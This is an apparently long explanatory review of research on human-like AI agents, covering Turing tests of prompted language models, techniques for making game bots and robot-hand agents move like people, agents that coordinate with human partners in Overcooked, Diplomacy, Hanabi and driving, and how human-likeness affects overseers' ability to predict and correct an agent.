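A test of conversation shows how much a verdict can depend on presentation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then chose which was the human. The programs were two language models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, instructed to adopt a human-like persona. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. They chose LLaMa 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance.

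Both models did much worse without a persona. *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the research, gives 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa. The instructions changed how each model presented itself, but not its underlying abilities. Bergen explains that the models succeeded by making mistakes as a person would, rather than by displaying knowledge. He adds that they could appear human but seemed less able to work out how to do so on their own.

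The judges were students at the university and paid participants recruited online. The students were slightly better at identifying the person, possibly because they could ask about life on campus. In a game, a judge who knows the level better than the bot does may have a similar advantage.

### What a pass measures

Passing as human does not require skill. Judges in the conversational test chose ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as the human 23% of the time, and GPT-4o, a far more capable model run without a persona, 21% of the time. In the 2008 BotPrize final, a bot got the most kills of any player but ranked eighth of ten for humanness. Skill can even count against a player if judges think it is too good to be human.

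A bot can pass without making the decisions people would make. UT^2 followed human paths, but its designers had evolved its fighting to do damage and then hidden the less human parts. MirrorBot copied human movements without any model of why a person would make them. If a judge crouched, the bot crouched too, whether or not a person would have done so in its place. Judges never see what a person would have done in the bot's situation, so they can only compare its behaviour with what they expect of people.

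Those expectations explain how a program can seem more human than real people do. People vary, and some of them match the judges' idea of a person better than others. Suppose that 60% of people chat in a relaxed way and 40% are stiff, and that a program is always relaxed. Judges choose at random between two relaxed partners, but prefer a relaxed partner to a stiff one 90% of the time. They will then choose the program in

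0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66

of the tests. The program beats the average person even though it never behaves like the stiff 40%. The chess agent that always plays the most common human move benefits in the same way.

The judges' idea of how a person plays may be the right standard for a game company that wants believable opponents. But anyone who uses a bot to predict people's decisions still has to compare its choices with recorded human ones.

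## Training game characters that move like people

A program that plays a shooter or a racing game has to approximate continuous steering and aiming by choosing an action many times a second. *Pixels to Play* (Yue, Green and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that plays 3D games from the screen image and makes 20 choices a second, or 12,000 in ten minutes. Each choice can combine a mouse movement with up to four keys. A chess player makes perhaps 40 decisions in a game, each from a short list of legal moves, so small errors have far more chances to compound in these 3D games than in chess.

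The speed also makes it harder to measure human-likeness by predicting people's actions. People hold a key down for many frames. If a player changes keys twice a second, a program that always repeats the player's previous action is right on 18 of every 20 frames, but it would never start or stop anything by itself. Yue and colleagues ran into this problem with a network that did well on recorded games but played badly until they stopped showing it past actions. Researchers who want characters to move like people therefore also compare whole paths of movement, count particular habits, or ask human judges, as BotPrize and the Navigation Turing Test did.

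### Aim, reaction time and effort

A person's eyes, hands and attention limit how they play, and a program has none of these limits unless its designers add them. Świechowski and Ślęzak list advantages that reveal that a player is a bot, including pixel-perfect aim, almost instant reactions, picking up items without looking at them and controlling units all over a map at once. In *Towards Human-Like RL*, Ho, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) report that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, sometimes reached 900 or even 1,500 actions a minute. People manage at most 600, so AlphaStar's developers capped its rate to make the comparison with people fair.

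Świechowski and Ślęzak observe that bots often become much weaker when their precise calculations are taken away, and then seem unconvincing because they are incompetent. For example, a shooter bot that has always won by firing first may never have learned to take cover.

Reinforcement learning also produces odd movement because the reward usually depends only on points. Swinging the view from side to side or turning in circles would tire or disorient a person, but it helps an agent find targets and carries no penalty. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that people's physical limits make their movements smooth and easy for others to predict.

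### Penalties for shaking and spinning

Ho and colleagues made these movements costly. They measured shaking over the agent's last eight turning actions by counting the changes between left and right and dividing by seven, the largest possible number. The sequence left, right, pause, left, left, right, pause, right contains three changes, so its cost is 3/7. Each full turn in one direction adds a spinning cost of one. If r is the game's reward and C the total cost, the agent learns from

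r′ = r − Λ × C.

A fixed Λ is hard to choose, because an agent that has not yet learned to play may find that standing still is the easiest way to avoid the penalty. Ho and colleagues therefore tied the penalty to the agent's recent average score, V:

Λ = W × sigmoid((V − V₀)/h).

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from zero to one, W is the maximum penalty, and h controls how gradually the penalty increases. The suggested value of V₀ is 80% of the best score that an agent reaches without any penalty. If that best score is 50 and h is 5, V₀ is 40, and the penalty is about 2% of its maximum when the agent averages 20 points and 88% when it averages 50. The agent therefore learns to play first and then to move more calmly.

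In a game of collecting yellow bananas and avoiding blue ones, the adaptive method nearly eliminated spinning and greatly reduced shaking, while the score fell slightly. A fixed penalty produced the lowest score and about as much spinning as no penalty. Eight people also played 80 games. Every agent outscored them, and a variant of the adaptive method shook about as often as they did.

The penalty did more harm in a game where the agent had to find a hidden platform. Looking around is useful there, but the penalty grew each time the score improved, which discouraged the behaviour that had improved it. In a laser-tag game, by contrast, the agent without a penalty stopped most of its shaking and spinning as it trained.

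A penalty removes only the habits that the designer defined. Ho and colleagues measured human-likeness by those two habits, so their results do not show whether the agents would have looked human to a judge. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* describes a more general method that detects repetitive loops without requiring anyone to specify which controls turn the camera, but it still targets only one kind of movement that doesn't look human.

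### Cloning shooter players with cheap sensors

Behavioural cloning doesn't require a list of bad habits. *Human-like Bots for Tactical Shooters Using Compute-Efficient Sensors* (Justesen, Kaselimi and colleagues, 2025) describes bots trained this way for a game resembling Valorant, a commercial shooter. The researchers came from the game-AI company modl.ai and Riot Games, Valorant's developer. In their game, two teams of two fight over a site where one side tries to plant a bomb. Each character has a pistol and two kinds of grenade.

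For commercial use, the network had to choose an action within a few milliseconds on a server without a graphics processor, according to *Autonomous Agents for Complex Simulations*, a presentation of the project (Togelius and Saremi, 2025). That ruled out working from screen images. Instead, the game casts a 15-by-15 grid of rays from the character, with more rays near the centre of the view, and records what they hit. Separate grids record walls, enemies, the teammate, the bomb, the bomb site, grenades, smoke and fire. The eight grids contain 1,800 numbers, compared with almost 200,000 in a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels.

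The network also receives the direction and distance of sounds such as footsteps and gunfire, and information about the state of the game. Convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, process the grids. Two LSTM layers then carry information across 64 time steps, so a bot can respond to an enemy who has just gone behind a wall. The network has about 24.5 million parameters.

Togelius and Saremi report that the network learned from less than 50 hours of play by people with a fairly wide range of skill. The team then trained it further on the top 75% of the data to make expert bots and on the bottom 75% to make novice bots. The two sets share two thirds of their data, which probably limits how different the two versions can be.

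The developers chose the final bots by testing them in the game rather than relying on prediction scores. They first ran candidate networks against copies of themselves, scripted bots and other trained bots, and recorded videos and statistics. People then played with and against the most promising candidates to check whether they behaved strangely, were enjoyable to play with and had the intended level of skill. Togelius and Saremi show bots guarding a planted bomb, waiting inside smoke and sneaking up to defuse a bomb. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often the bots behave this way.

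People screened the networks, so any human-likeness in the final bots comes from cloning combined with human selection. Togelius and Saremi give no win rate against people, so their presentation does not show how much strength the bots lost by imitating people.

### A vocabulary of human movements

A third approach lets an agent pursue reward but restricts the movements it can use. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, call their version Macro Action Quantization, or MAQ. Their experiments used a simulated robot hand, not a game. The hand had to open a door, hammer a nail, twirl a pen, and lift and move a ball. The main version of MAQ works as follows:

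1. The program cuts recordings of people doing the task into overlapping sequences of nine consecutive actions, and notes the situation in which each sequence began.
2. A neural network learns to compress each sequence into one of 16 codes, and to reconstruct the sequence from the code and the situation. With so few codes, each has to represent a common type of movement. The same code can produce a slightly different movement when the hand is in a different position.
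3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to choose among the codes. The network turns the chosen code into nine actions, the hand performs all of them, and the policy then chooses again.

An attempt lasts at most 200 time steps, so the agent makes at most 23 choices from 16 options. An ordinary agent would set the position of every joint up to 200 times.

Each task had 25 human demonstrations, 22 for training and three for testing. Guo and colleagues added MAQ to three reinforcement-learning algorithms. The strongest, RLPD, learns by trial and error and also reuses the human demonstrations. The table compares RLPD with a behavioural clone. The similarity score aligns two sequences of positions, even if one is slower, and measures the remaining distance between them. A score of 1 means the agent is as close to the test demonstrations as they are to each other, and 0 means it is no closer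 than an agent acting at random.

| Task | Success: clone | Success: RLPD | Success: RLPD with MAQ | Similarity: clone | Similarity: RLPD | Similarity: RLPD with MAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 2% | 96% | 93% | 0.18 | −0.06 | 0.76 |
| Hammer | 0% | 100% | 56% | −0.16 | −0.03 | 0.68 |
| Pen | 40% | 62% | 42% | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Ball | 1% | 14% | 17% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Average | 11% | 68% | 52% | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.56 |

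RLPD learned partly from human demonstrations, yet on three of the four tasks its movements were about as far from people's as random movements were. The reward had led it to other ways of completing the tasks. For example, it opened the door by pressing the handle with the back of its hand, and one evaluator described the hand as "glitching" through the handle. Including human demonstrations in the training data does not keep an agent human-like unless something also keeps its behavior close to them.

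With RLPD, MAQ lowered the average success rate by 16 percentage points, although Guo and colleagues say that it improved similarity without significantly sacrificing success. Their claim holds for the door task, but twirling the pen became much less successful for almost no gain in similarity. MAQ raised average success with two weaker algorithms, from 14% to 39% with IQL and from 19% to 28% with SAC. A small set of useful movements probably helps a weak learner find a solution but rules out some solutions that a strong learner could have found by itself.

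Agents trained with MAQ succeed less often partly because they move at a human pace. People took an average of 451 steps to hammer the nail, but the agents had only 200. When Guo and colleagues allowed 450 steps, MAQ's success rate rose from 56% to 72%, still below the 100% that RLPD reached in 200 steps. MAQ's success rates also varied widely between training runs.

The vocabulary also depends on the demonstrations. When the researchers built it from only the lowest-scoring quarter of the door demonstrations, success fell from 93% to 3%, but the hammer task was hardly affected.

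### The study with 19 evaluators

Nineteen people watched pairs of videos, one of a human demonstration and one of an agent, and chose the video they thought showed the human. They chose RLPD with MAQ 39% of the time, compared with 24% for RLPD alone and 24% for the clone. Guessing would have given about 50%. Each evaluator saw each agent once per task, so each percentage rests on at most 76 choices and has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The improvement over RLPD is therefore only slightly larger than chance would readily explain.

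In another test, the evaluators compared agents with each other as well as with people. Human demonstrations won 74% of their comparisons and RLPD with MAQ won 71%. Guo and colleagues treat the agent's result as comparable to human performance, but these percentages include wins over agents that looked plainly artificial. The direct comparison with people is better evidence, and in that test the evaluators still picked the person 61% of the time.

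In the hammering task, four evaluators ranked IQL with MAQ as the most human-like, although that agent had a success rate of zero.

MAQ would need changes before it could control a character in a shooter. At 20 actions a second, a sequence of nine lasts 0.45 seconds, and the agent cannot respond to anything new until the sequence ends. That is roughly twice as long as people take to react to something they see. On the hand tasks, where nothing unexpected happens, longer sequences improved both success and similarity. With sequences of a single action, average success was 25%.

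### What the constraint costs

The three approaches constrain movement to be human-like through the data, the reward or the set of available actions. Only the hand experiments compare two of them on the same tasks.

| Place of the constraint | What the designer needs | Measured cost in task success |
|---|---|---|
| Data (behavioural cloning) | Enough recordings to cover the whole task | On the hand tasks, 11% success compared with 68% for RLPD |
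| Reward (penalties) | A definition of each unwanted habit | A slightly lower score when collecting bananas, and a larger loss when finding the hidden platform |
| Available actions (MAQ) | Recordings of the movements needed | On the hand tasks, 52% success compared with 68% for RLPD |

The clone learned from only 22 demonstrations and had no practice, so its low score does not show that cloning always lowers scores this much. Penalties seem to lower scores the least, but they also restrict movement the least, since an agent can satisfy them and still move in ways no person would. MAQ rules out many more unhuman movements, but it does not make the agent choose among the remaining ones in a human order or for human reasons, because the agent picks each code only to earn reward.

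Smooth movement is only part of what makes a character seem human to players. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 people played against three kinds of agent and chose the one that seemed most human. Nine chose an agent in which a language model planned and a policy trained by reinforcement learning carried out the plan, five chose one that used reinforcement learning alone, and one chose a scripted bot. The combined agent won 25.6% of its games against human teams, compared with 13.3% for the scripted bot and 1.1% for reinforcement learning alone. Players said the agents seemed human when they adapted or picked up health at a sensible moment. However, no agent's average rating for human-likeness was above neutral.

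### Large models trained on gameplay

Since 2025, developers have applied behavioural cloning to far larger collections of games, and their published results mostly concern competence. In *Pixels to Play*, Yue and colleagues describe their program's behaviour as recognisably human-like, but they evaluated its play only informally and judged it to be at novice level. In a follow-up, *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026), Yue, Salia and colleagues trained a model on more than 8,300 hours of human play. They report a level of skill "competitive with human play" in several 3D games.

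In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 40,000 hours of online video from more than 1,000 games. They chose videos that include a picture of the player's gamepad, so that a program could read which buttons were being pressed. They tested the model on 30 tasks in ten games and measured only how often it completed them.

Two design choices make NitroGen's behaviour less like a person's. Its training data excludes stretches of video in which the player was inactive more than half the time, because the model was otherwise idle too often. This filter kept 55% of the data and removed much of the waiting and hesitation in human play. The game also freezes while the model chooses its next actions, so slow decisions carry no penalty, and a model can match a person's score without being able to react as fast.

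The model in *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) plays in real time, without pauses. It learned from more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games and finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours. Zou reports that controlling the character is no longer the main difficulty and that most recurring failures involve memory and learning during play. The main results, completed storylines and hours of progress, measure capability, as does *GameHorizon Suite* (2026), a dataset and benchmark covering 21 games.

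The supply of recordings is still growing. The company General Intuition trains models on gameplay from the clip-sharing service Medal, which is on track to receive three billion clips a year, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026). Players probably save their best and funniest moments more often than ordinary ones, so even a model that imitated these clips perfectly might not play like a typical person.

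*Stack more levels* (2026), a smaller project, did measure both competence and human-likeness. It trained agents to play Super Mario by reinforcement learning, then adjusted them towards human demonstrations. It reports win rates and the equivalent of move-matching accuracy on 95 unseen human recordings. Both measures can overstate how well an agent does. In the experiments on the number of training levels, a level counted as won if the agent finished it in any of ten attempts, so an agent that succeeds on one attempt in five would be credited with winning about 89% of levels. Mario players spend much of their time running right, so an agent that only ran right could still match many of their actions.

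## Playing alongside people

When the other player does worse than an agent expected, this only helps the agent in a competitive game, but it hurts both players in a cooperative one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two tiny games. In the competitive game, the agent picks the branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 when the person errs. In the cooperative game, the agent picks the branch that earns 8 points if both sides play well, but they get 1, the worst possible result, when the person errs.

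Two players can fail to cooperate even when neither makes a mistake, because they may follow different conventions. Two cooks who meet in a narrow passage, for example, can get by if both keep left or both keep right. An agent trained by self-play learns one of these conventions by chance. If a game has ten such choices and an agent learns each at random, two separately trained agents will agree on all ten in only 1 of 1,024 pairings on average, even though each plays perfectly with a copy of itself.

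Many cooperative games also depend on conventions, shared habits that give an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. Carroll and colleagues cite Hanabi agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to tell a partner that the newest card was playable, a convention no person would understand immediately. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that learning agents from separate training runs scored slightly above zero when they played together.

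### Two cooks in one kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested whether human data would help, using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and serve it, as many times as they can before time runs out. In some of the game's five kitchens, the cooks easily get in each other's way, and in one, neither cook can make and serve a soup alone.

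The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained two behavioural clones on separate halves of the data. One clone was the practice partner for a reinforcement learning agent, and the other stood in for a person in the tests. Other agents practised only with copies of themselves or with a population of learning agents. These agents did very well with their training partners but much worse with the stand-in. They struggled to match even a plain clone, and the agent that had practised with a clone did far better.

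Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person with one type of agent. The agent that had practised with a clone scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people adapt and the human stand-in used there could not. In one kitchen, self-play agents kept carrying soup out by the same route even when someone was in the way, and people learned to keep clear.

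Other failures were harder to work around. In a kitchen with two pots, self-play agents used only one and waited for the person to deliver soup from it while the person was busy filling the other.

The most successful agent learned to respond well to a human-like partner. It was not trained to imitate people or rewarded for acting like them. An accurate model of the partner may therefore matter more for cooperation than the agent's own human-likeness.

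### Varied partners instead of human data

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. Clones act more randomly than self-play agents, so practising with a clone might simply prepare an agent for a wider range of situations. They thought this unlikely, but *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method based on the idea that variety is what matters.

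Strouse and colleagues trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting weights, and saved each one before training, halfway to its final score and at the end. The resulting 96 partners had different habits and levels of skill. A new agent then learned to play well with all of them, while the partners stayed fixed. The researchers call this method fictitious co-play.

In games with 114 people, this agent scored higher than agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a human clone. Without the early, unskilled copies among its training partners, its average score fell from 10.6 soups to 4.7 with a stand-in for a person, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with partners that acted at random.

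The result shows that an agent can learn to work with people without human data, at least in this game. It is weaker evidence that human data adds little, because the rival agent's clone learned from very few games. Strouse and colleagues collected only five games between people for each kitchen and split them between two clones.

Later work varies the setting as well as the partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) compares six methods in games with 73 people and reports that combining varied partners with varied kitchens worked better than the earlier methods.

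### Diplodocus

Diplomacy is harder because each player has to cooperate with some opponents and compete with others, and it has far more possible actions. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studies the version without messages, whereas Meta's Cicero also negotiates in writing. An earlier program, DORA, learned the version without messages by self-play, with no human data. The same approach produced superhuman play in a two-player variant, but in the seven-player game DORA played poorly with anyone but copies of itself.

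Bakhtin and colleagues' program, Diplodocus, also learns by self-play, but it chooses its moves during training with a search anchored to a human clone, an extension of piKL-hedge. Its estimates of who is winning are therefore based on play continuing in a fairly human way. To allow for different kinds of player, the search repeatedly draws a value between 0.0001 and 0.1 for each player's λ, which sets the penalty for departing from the clone. After the first turn, Diplodocus chooses its own orders with λ at 0.0001, so it can maximize its own score almost freely while still modeling many of the others as playing like people.

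The researchers ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one bot. The people knew a bot was playing but not which player it was. A player's score depends on the territory held at the end, and the average score is again 14.3%. The table lists the bots' Elo ranks among the 43 participants, human and bot, who played at least five games.

| Bot | How it learned | Average score | Rank |
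|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a human anchor | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker anchor for some players | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Practice against human clones | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

Each bot played 50 games, and the standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points. Diplodocus-High led DORA by 14 points, nearly three times the standard error of that difference. It led BRBot by only four points, which chance could explain. The best-ranked person averaged 25% over 13 games, so the tournament does not show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge.

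Games among programs separated the methods more clearly. Against a mixed population, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%. A program that started from a human clone and then trained by self-play, with no penalty for departing from human play, scored 15%. Without that penalty, self-play gradually moved the program away from human play. Its accuracy at matching human moves fell as training went on, as DORA's did, while Diplodocus-High's stayed high.

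### Half an hour of human driving

Driving also depends on shared habits, such as which side of the road to use and who gives way. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked how much human data an anchor needs. Their simulated cars earned +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road, a reward that doesn't require human-like driving.

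They first trained a clone on a small sample of recorded driving. They then trained a new policy by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, with a KL penalty for departing from the clone. To test the policy, they had it control one car in each of 10,000 unfamiliar scenes while the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

| Human data in the anchor | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal without either a collision or leaving the road |
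|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Adding half an hour of recorded human driving to self-play training cut the collisions that the controlled car caused by two thirds. An imitation-learning system caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes when trained on 52 days of driving, and in 12.5% when trained on 30 minutes. Self-play needs so little human data because the car learns to drive through self-play, and the recordings only steer it towards human habits.

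Despite this improvement, the cars with an anchor left the road about twice as often, so the overall success rate with 30 minutes of data was almost the same as without any. The recorded drivers also could not react to the car. A real driver might brake for an aggressive car or be confused by a hesitant one, so the test measures how well a car fits into human traffic but not how people would respond to it.

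### Stand-ins for people in Hanabi

Researchers often use clones as stand-ins for people, as in the Overcooked tests. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduces a shared benchmark, AH2AC2, based on this idea. The team trained clones on 147,621 Hanabi games from hanab.live, then improved them through self-play with a penalty for departing from the original clones' play.

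The extra training made the stand-ins much more reliable. The two-player clones lost all their points in 11% and 18% of games with copies of themselves, while the improved versions did so in at most 0.1%. But their accuracy in predicting human actions fell by three percentage points for one and eight for the other, to 63% for both.

Entrants may train on 3,079 of the human games, including 1,858 two-player games. Each agent then plays 1,000 games with the stand-ins. The table shows the first two-player results, from 2025. Log loss measures how well an agent predicts human actions in unseen games.

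| Agent | Uses human games | Average score out of 25 | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | No | 21.0 | 1.33 |
| Practice with a human clone | Yes | 19.4 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious co-play | No | 14.0 | 3.52 |
| Self-play with a human anchor | Yes | 12.8 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | No | 10.2 | 12.60 |
| Clone | Yes | 2.1 | 0.86 |

The clone predicted people best but was the worst partner. It had learned from few games, and it lost all its points in at least half of the games it played. The agent that practised with a clone predicted people very badly but scored more than nine times as much as the clone did. Human-likeness, as measured by log loss, was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a good score with these partners.

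Off-belief learning did best by avoiding private habits. It trains a series of agents, starting with a level-1 agent that learns to interpret past actions as if its partner had chosen them at random, so it takes them at face value. Each later agent learns to interpret actions as if the agent one level below had chosen them. Separate training runs therefore start from the same point and tend to develop compatible habits. The table shows the level-4 agent.

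Fictitious co-play did much worse in Hanabi than it had in Overcooked, although Dizdarević and colleagues trained it with 144 practice partners. Hanabi allows so many different conventions that even a large population of partners may not include the ones people use. They trained only one fictitious co-play agent, so the result could also be partly due to chance.

Larger amounts of human data helped more. An agent that practised with a clone trained on the entire collection scored 22.6, higher than off-belief learning. Unlike driving, Hanabi seems to need a lot of human data, probably because many of its conventions come up only occasionally. All these scores come from games with stand-ins, which Dizdarević and colleagues say still need testing in games with people.

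### Measuring conventions directly

A low score with a new partner suggests that two players' conventions differ, but not which ones. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measure conventions from the plays themselves. When someone plays a Hanabi card, a program calculates the exact probability that the play will fail, given the literal content of all the hints so far and the cards that the player can see. The convention gap is the average predicted failure rate minus the actual one:

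convention gap = mean predicted probability of failure − actual failure rate.

In the researchers' example, five plays have predicted failure probabilities of 40%, 40%, 40%, 20% and 60%, an average of 40%. If one fails, the actual rate is 20%, a gap of 20 percentage points. This means the players knew more than the literal content of the hints. It does not prove that they had agreed on a meaning, because a gap also appears when a partner tends to hint at playable cards.

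Fukushima and Puphal compared 9,017 plays by 155 people on hanab.live with plays by five levels of off-belief agents. The gap was 1.6 points for level 1, 21.7 for level 5 and 26.2 for people (95% confidence interval 24.1 to 28.3). Yet the level-5 agent averaged 24.16 points per game when paired with a copy of itself, while the people averaged 18.52.

A larger gap therefore doesn't indicate greater skill. Players who play only cards they have fully identified never fail and have a gap of zero. Those who rely on what their partner meant can play sooner but can still lose points through poor discards or wasted hints.

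One convention accounts for three quarters of the level-5 agent's gap. When its partner gives a colour hint about a card, the agent treats the hint as an instruction to play that card. Based only on what the hints literally say, these plays should fail 41.1% of the time, but only 0.8% do, a gap of 40.3 points. People use the same convention just as successfully, with a gap of 40.9 points.

The agents lack the human habit of hinting about one card to get a partner to play another, which players on the site call a finesse. Immediately after a colour hint about another card, people sometimes played a card that had received no hints. These plays were predicted to fail 69.6% of the time but failed 5.7% of the time. Across all plays that followed a colour hint about a different card, the gap between predicted and actual failure rates was 61.3 percentage points for people and 13.7 for the level-5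 agent. Such plays made up 2.6% of human plays and 0.3% of the agent's.

Fukushima and Puphal suggest the training method may be unable to express this habit, because each level interprets hints as if a fixed earlier policy had given them. They found the same human pattern in the games that AH2AC2 released. But both collections come from a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so people who have just learned the rules may play quite differently.

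Agents of different levels can score worse together when only one of them uses a convention. A level-1 agent averaged 21.1 points with a copy of itself but 19.3 with the much stronger level-5 agent. The level-5 agent kept playing cards after colour hints that its partner had not meant as instructions, and 13.3% of those plays failed. Levels 2 to 5 worked well together because they share most of their conventions.

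Partners who share several conventions can often manage without one of them. When the researchers prevented the level-5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the average score fell by two points, and the agents made many of the same plays a turn later. The researchers also blocked the eight narrower types of play that contributed most to the gap. Blocking each type separately produced reductions that added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight at once lowered the score by 1.84.

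### What clones may leave out

If a clone lacks some human conventions, an agent could play well with it and still misunderstand people. Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 of the AH2AC2 games to check whether it lacked any. The clone always lost all its points when paired with a copy of itself, so they measured its conventions in games with the level-5 agent.

The clone had learned the common response to colour hints. In one frequent situation, its gap was 59.9 points, compared with 56.8 for the level-5 agent. But it had not learned the finesse. After a colour hint about a different card, its gap was −5.7 points, compared with 61.3 for people. When it played its newest card without a hint about that card, it failed 95.5% of the time. A clone of the level-5 agent, trained on a similar number of games, kept most of that agent's conventions, so the method and the amount of data were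 adequate for common habits.

Rarity is a plausible explanation, since plays of unhinted newest cards make up only about 1% of the training data. But the clone's partner, the level-5 agent, rarely uses the finesse, so even a perfect copy of a human player would see meanings in its hints that were not there, and would fail. A fairer test would pair the clone with people, or with a partner that uses the finesse as they do.

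The finding is still a reason for caution about stand-ins, because a clone can match people on average but differ from them in rare situations. Fukushima and Puphal did not test AH2AC2's stand-ins, which learned from far more games than the clone did and then practised by self-play, so it is unknown whether they have this weakness.

### Which partners people prefer

A good team score does not guarantee that people like their partner. In Strouse and colleagues' Overcooked study, people preferred the agent trained with a human clone to the one trained in a population of agents, although the number of soups delivered did not differ significantly between the two.

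*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that in Hanabi, people considered agents with hand-written rules better teammates than learned agents, even though the learned agents performed slightly better. A 2021 study of Hanabi teams also found that people did not necessarily prefer the partners they scored higher with. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger follow-up to that study by its lead researcher and several colleagues.

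In the follow-up, 241 people each played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing which agents they were. They then rated each partner on teamwork, trust, predictability and whether it seemed to understand them. Ratings correlated only weakly with team score (0.35, or 0.20 excluding an agent that moved at random), even though participants earned more money for higher scores.

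An agent called Other-Play was among the best at playing with unfamiliar programs, but people rated it about as poorly as a rule-based bot. Off-belief agents were among the highest rated, which shows that people can prefer a learned partner to a rule-based one.

Visible mistakes seem to matter a great deal to human partners. Participants could press a button when a partner's move looked questionable. When they pressed it after an agent played a card, 43% of the time the hints had already shown that the card was unplayable. Siu and colleagues also estimate that discarding a known playable card one percentage point more often would lower an agent's rating by nine points out of 35. That figure is an extrapolation, because no agent except the random one made this mistake in more than about 0.5% of its moves. With only eight agents, it is also hard to separate the effect of one habit from that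 of their other differences.

Siu and colleagues suggest that an agent should avoid moves that look irrational, even when they would help later, or explain them in advance. An agent trained to imitate people might avoid such moves without special effort, but the experiment could not test this because the developers of such agents had not released their models.

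## Whether people can predict and check a human-like agent

People who oversee an agent may need to predict its next action, predict where it will fail, or notice that something has already gone wrong. Someone can be good at one of these and bad at another. In the chess position where advancing the pawn to b6 is tempting but wrong, a club player can easily guess that an agent trained to imitate club players will advance the pawn, because the move tempts the club player too. For the same reason, the club player will not expect the move to be a mistake and may not notice afterwards that it was one.

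Human-likeness could make an agent easier to predict but harder to correct. Suppose an agent blunders in 20 of 100 positions, and an overseer of equal strength would also blunder in 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, the overseer would misjudge about four of the agent's blunders and could catch the other 16. If they make the same mistakes, the overseer would catch none, despite being much better at predicting what the agent will do.

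An overseer has to predict what a program will do. Move-matching scores, such as those Monroe and colleagues report for Maia-3, don't show whether an overseer can do this, because they measure how well the program predicts people.

### Using one's own judgement as a model of the agent

The argument for human-likeness is that overseers can use themselves as a rough model of a human-like agent. They can predict what it will do by asking what they would do in its place, without knowing anything about its neural network. Overseers can't do this with strong chess engines. Zhang and colleagues, who built Allie, describe the moves of such engines as inscrutable even to experts.

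People can predict other people's moves in games. In one experiment in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, participants watched recorded matches of unfamiliar games and predicted the next move at three points. Their predictions gave the moves players made about as much probability as the study's computer model of novice play did. The experiment did not include an artificial player, so how well its result applies to an agent depends on how closely the agent resembles a person.

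An experiment on social media feeds gives a better idea of what makes a program predictable. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, proposed that a person can predict an algorithm only if the idea behind it comes readily to mind, that idea forms a single concept, and the algorithm applies the concept as the person would. They assigned 1,250 people to 25 ranking algorithms, about 50 to each. Participants studied a ranked feed of political posts, practised predicting which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, and then made more predictions without feedback.

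People were right 85% of the time for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time for the rest, where guessing would give 50%. Every algorithm in the first group scored higher than every algorithm in the second. Computational simplicity did not matter much. People could predict a large language model's ranking of posts by writing quality, but not a simple ranking by the proportion of commas, because few of them thought of commas. Adding random noise to a ranking by number of likes reduced accuracy to slightly over 60%.

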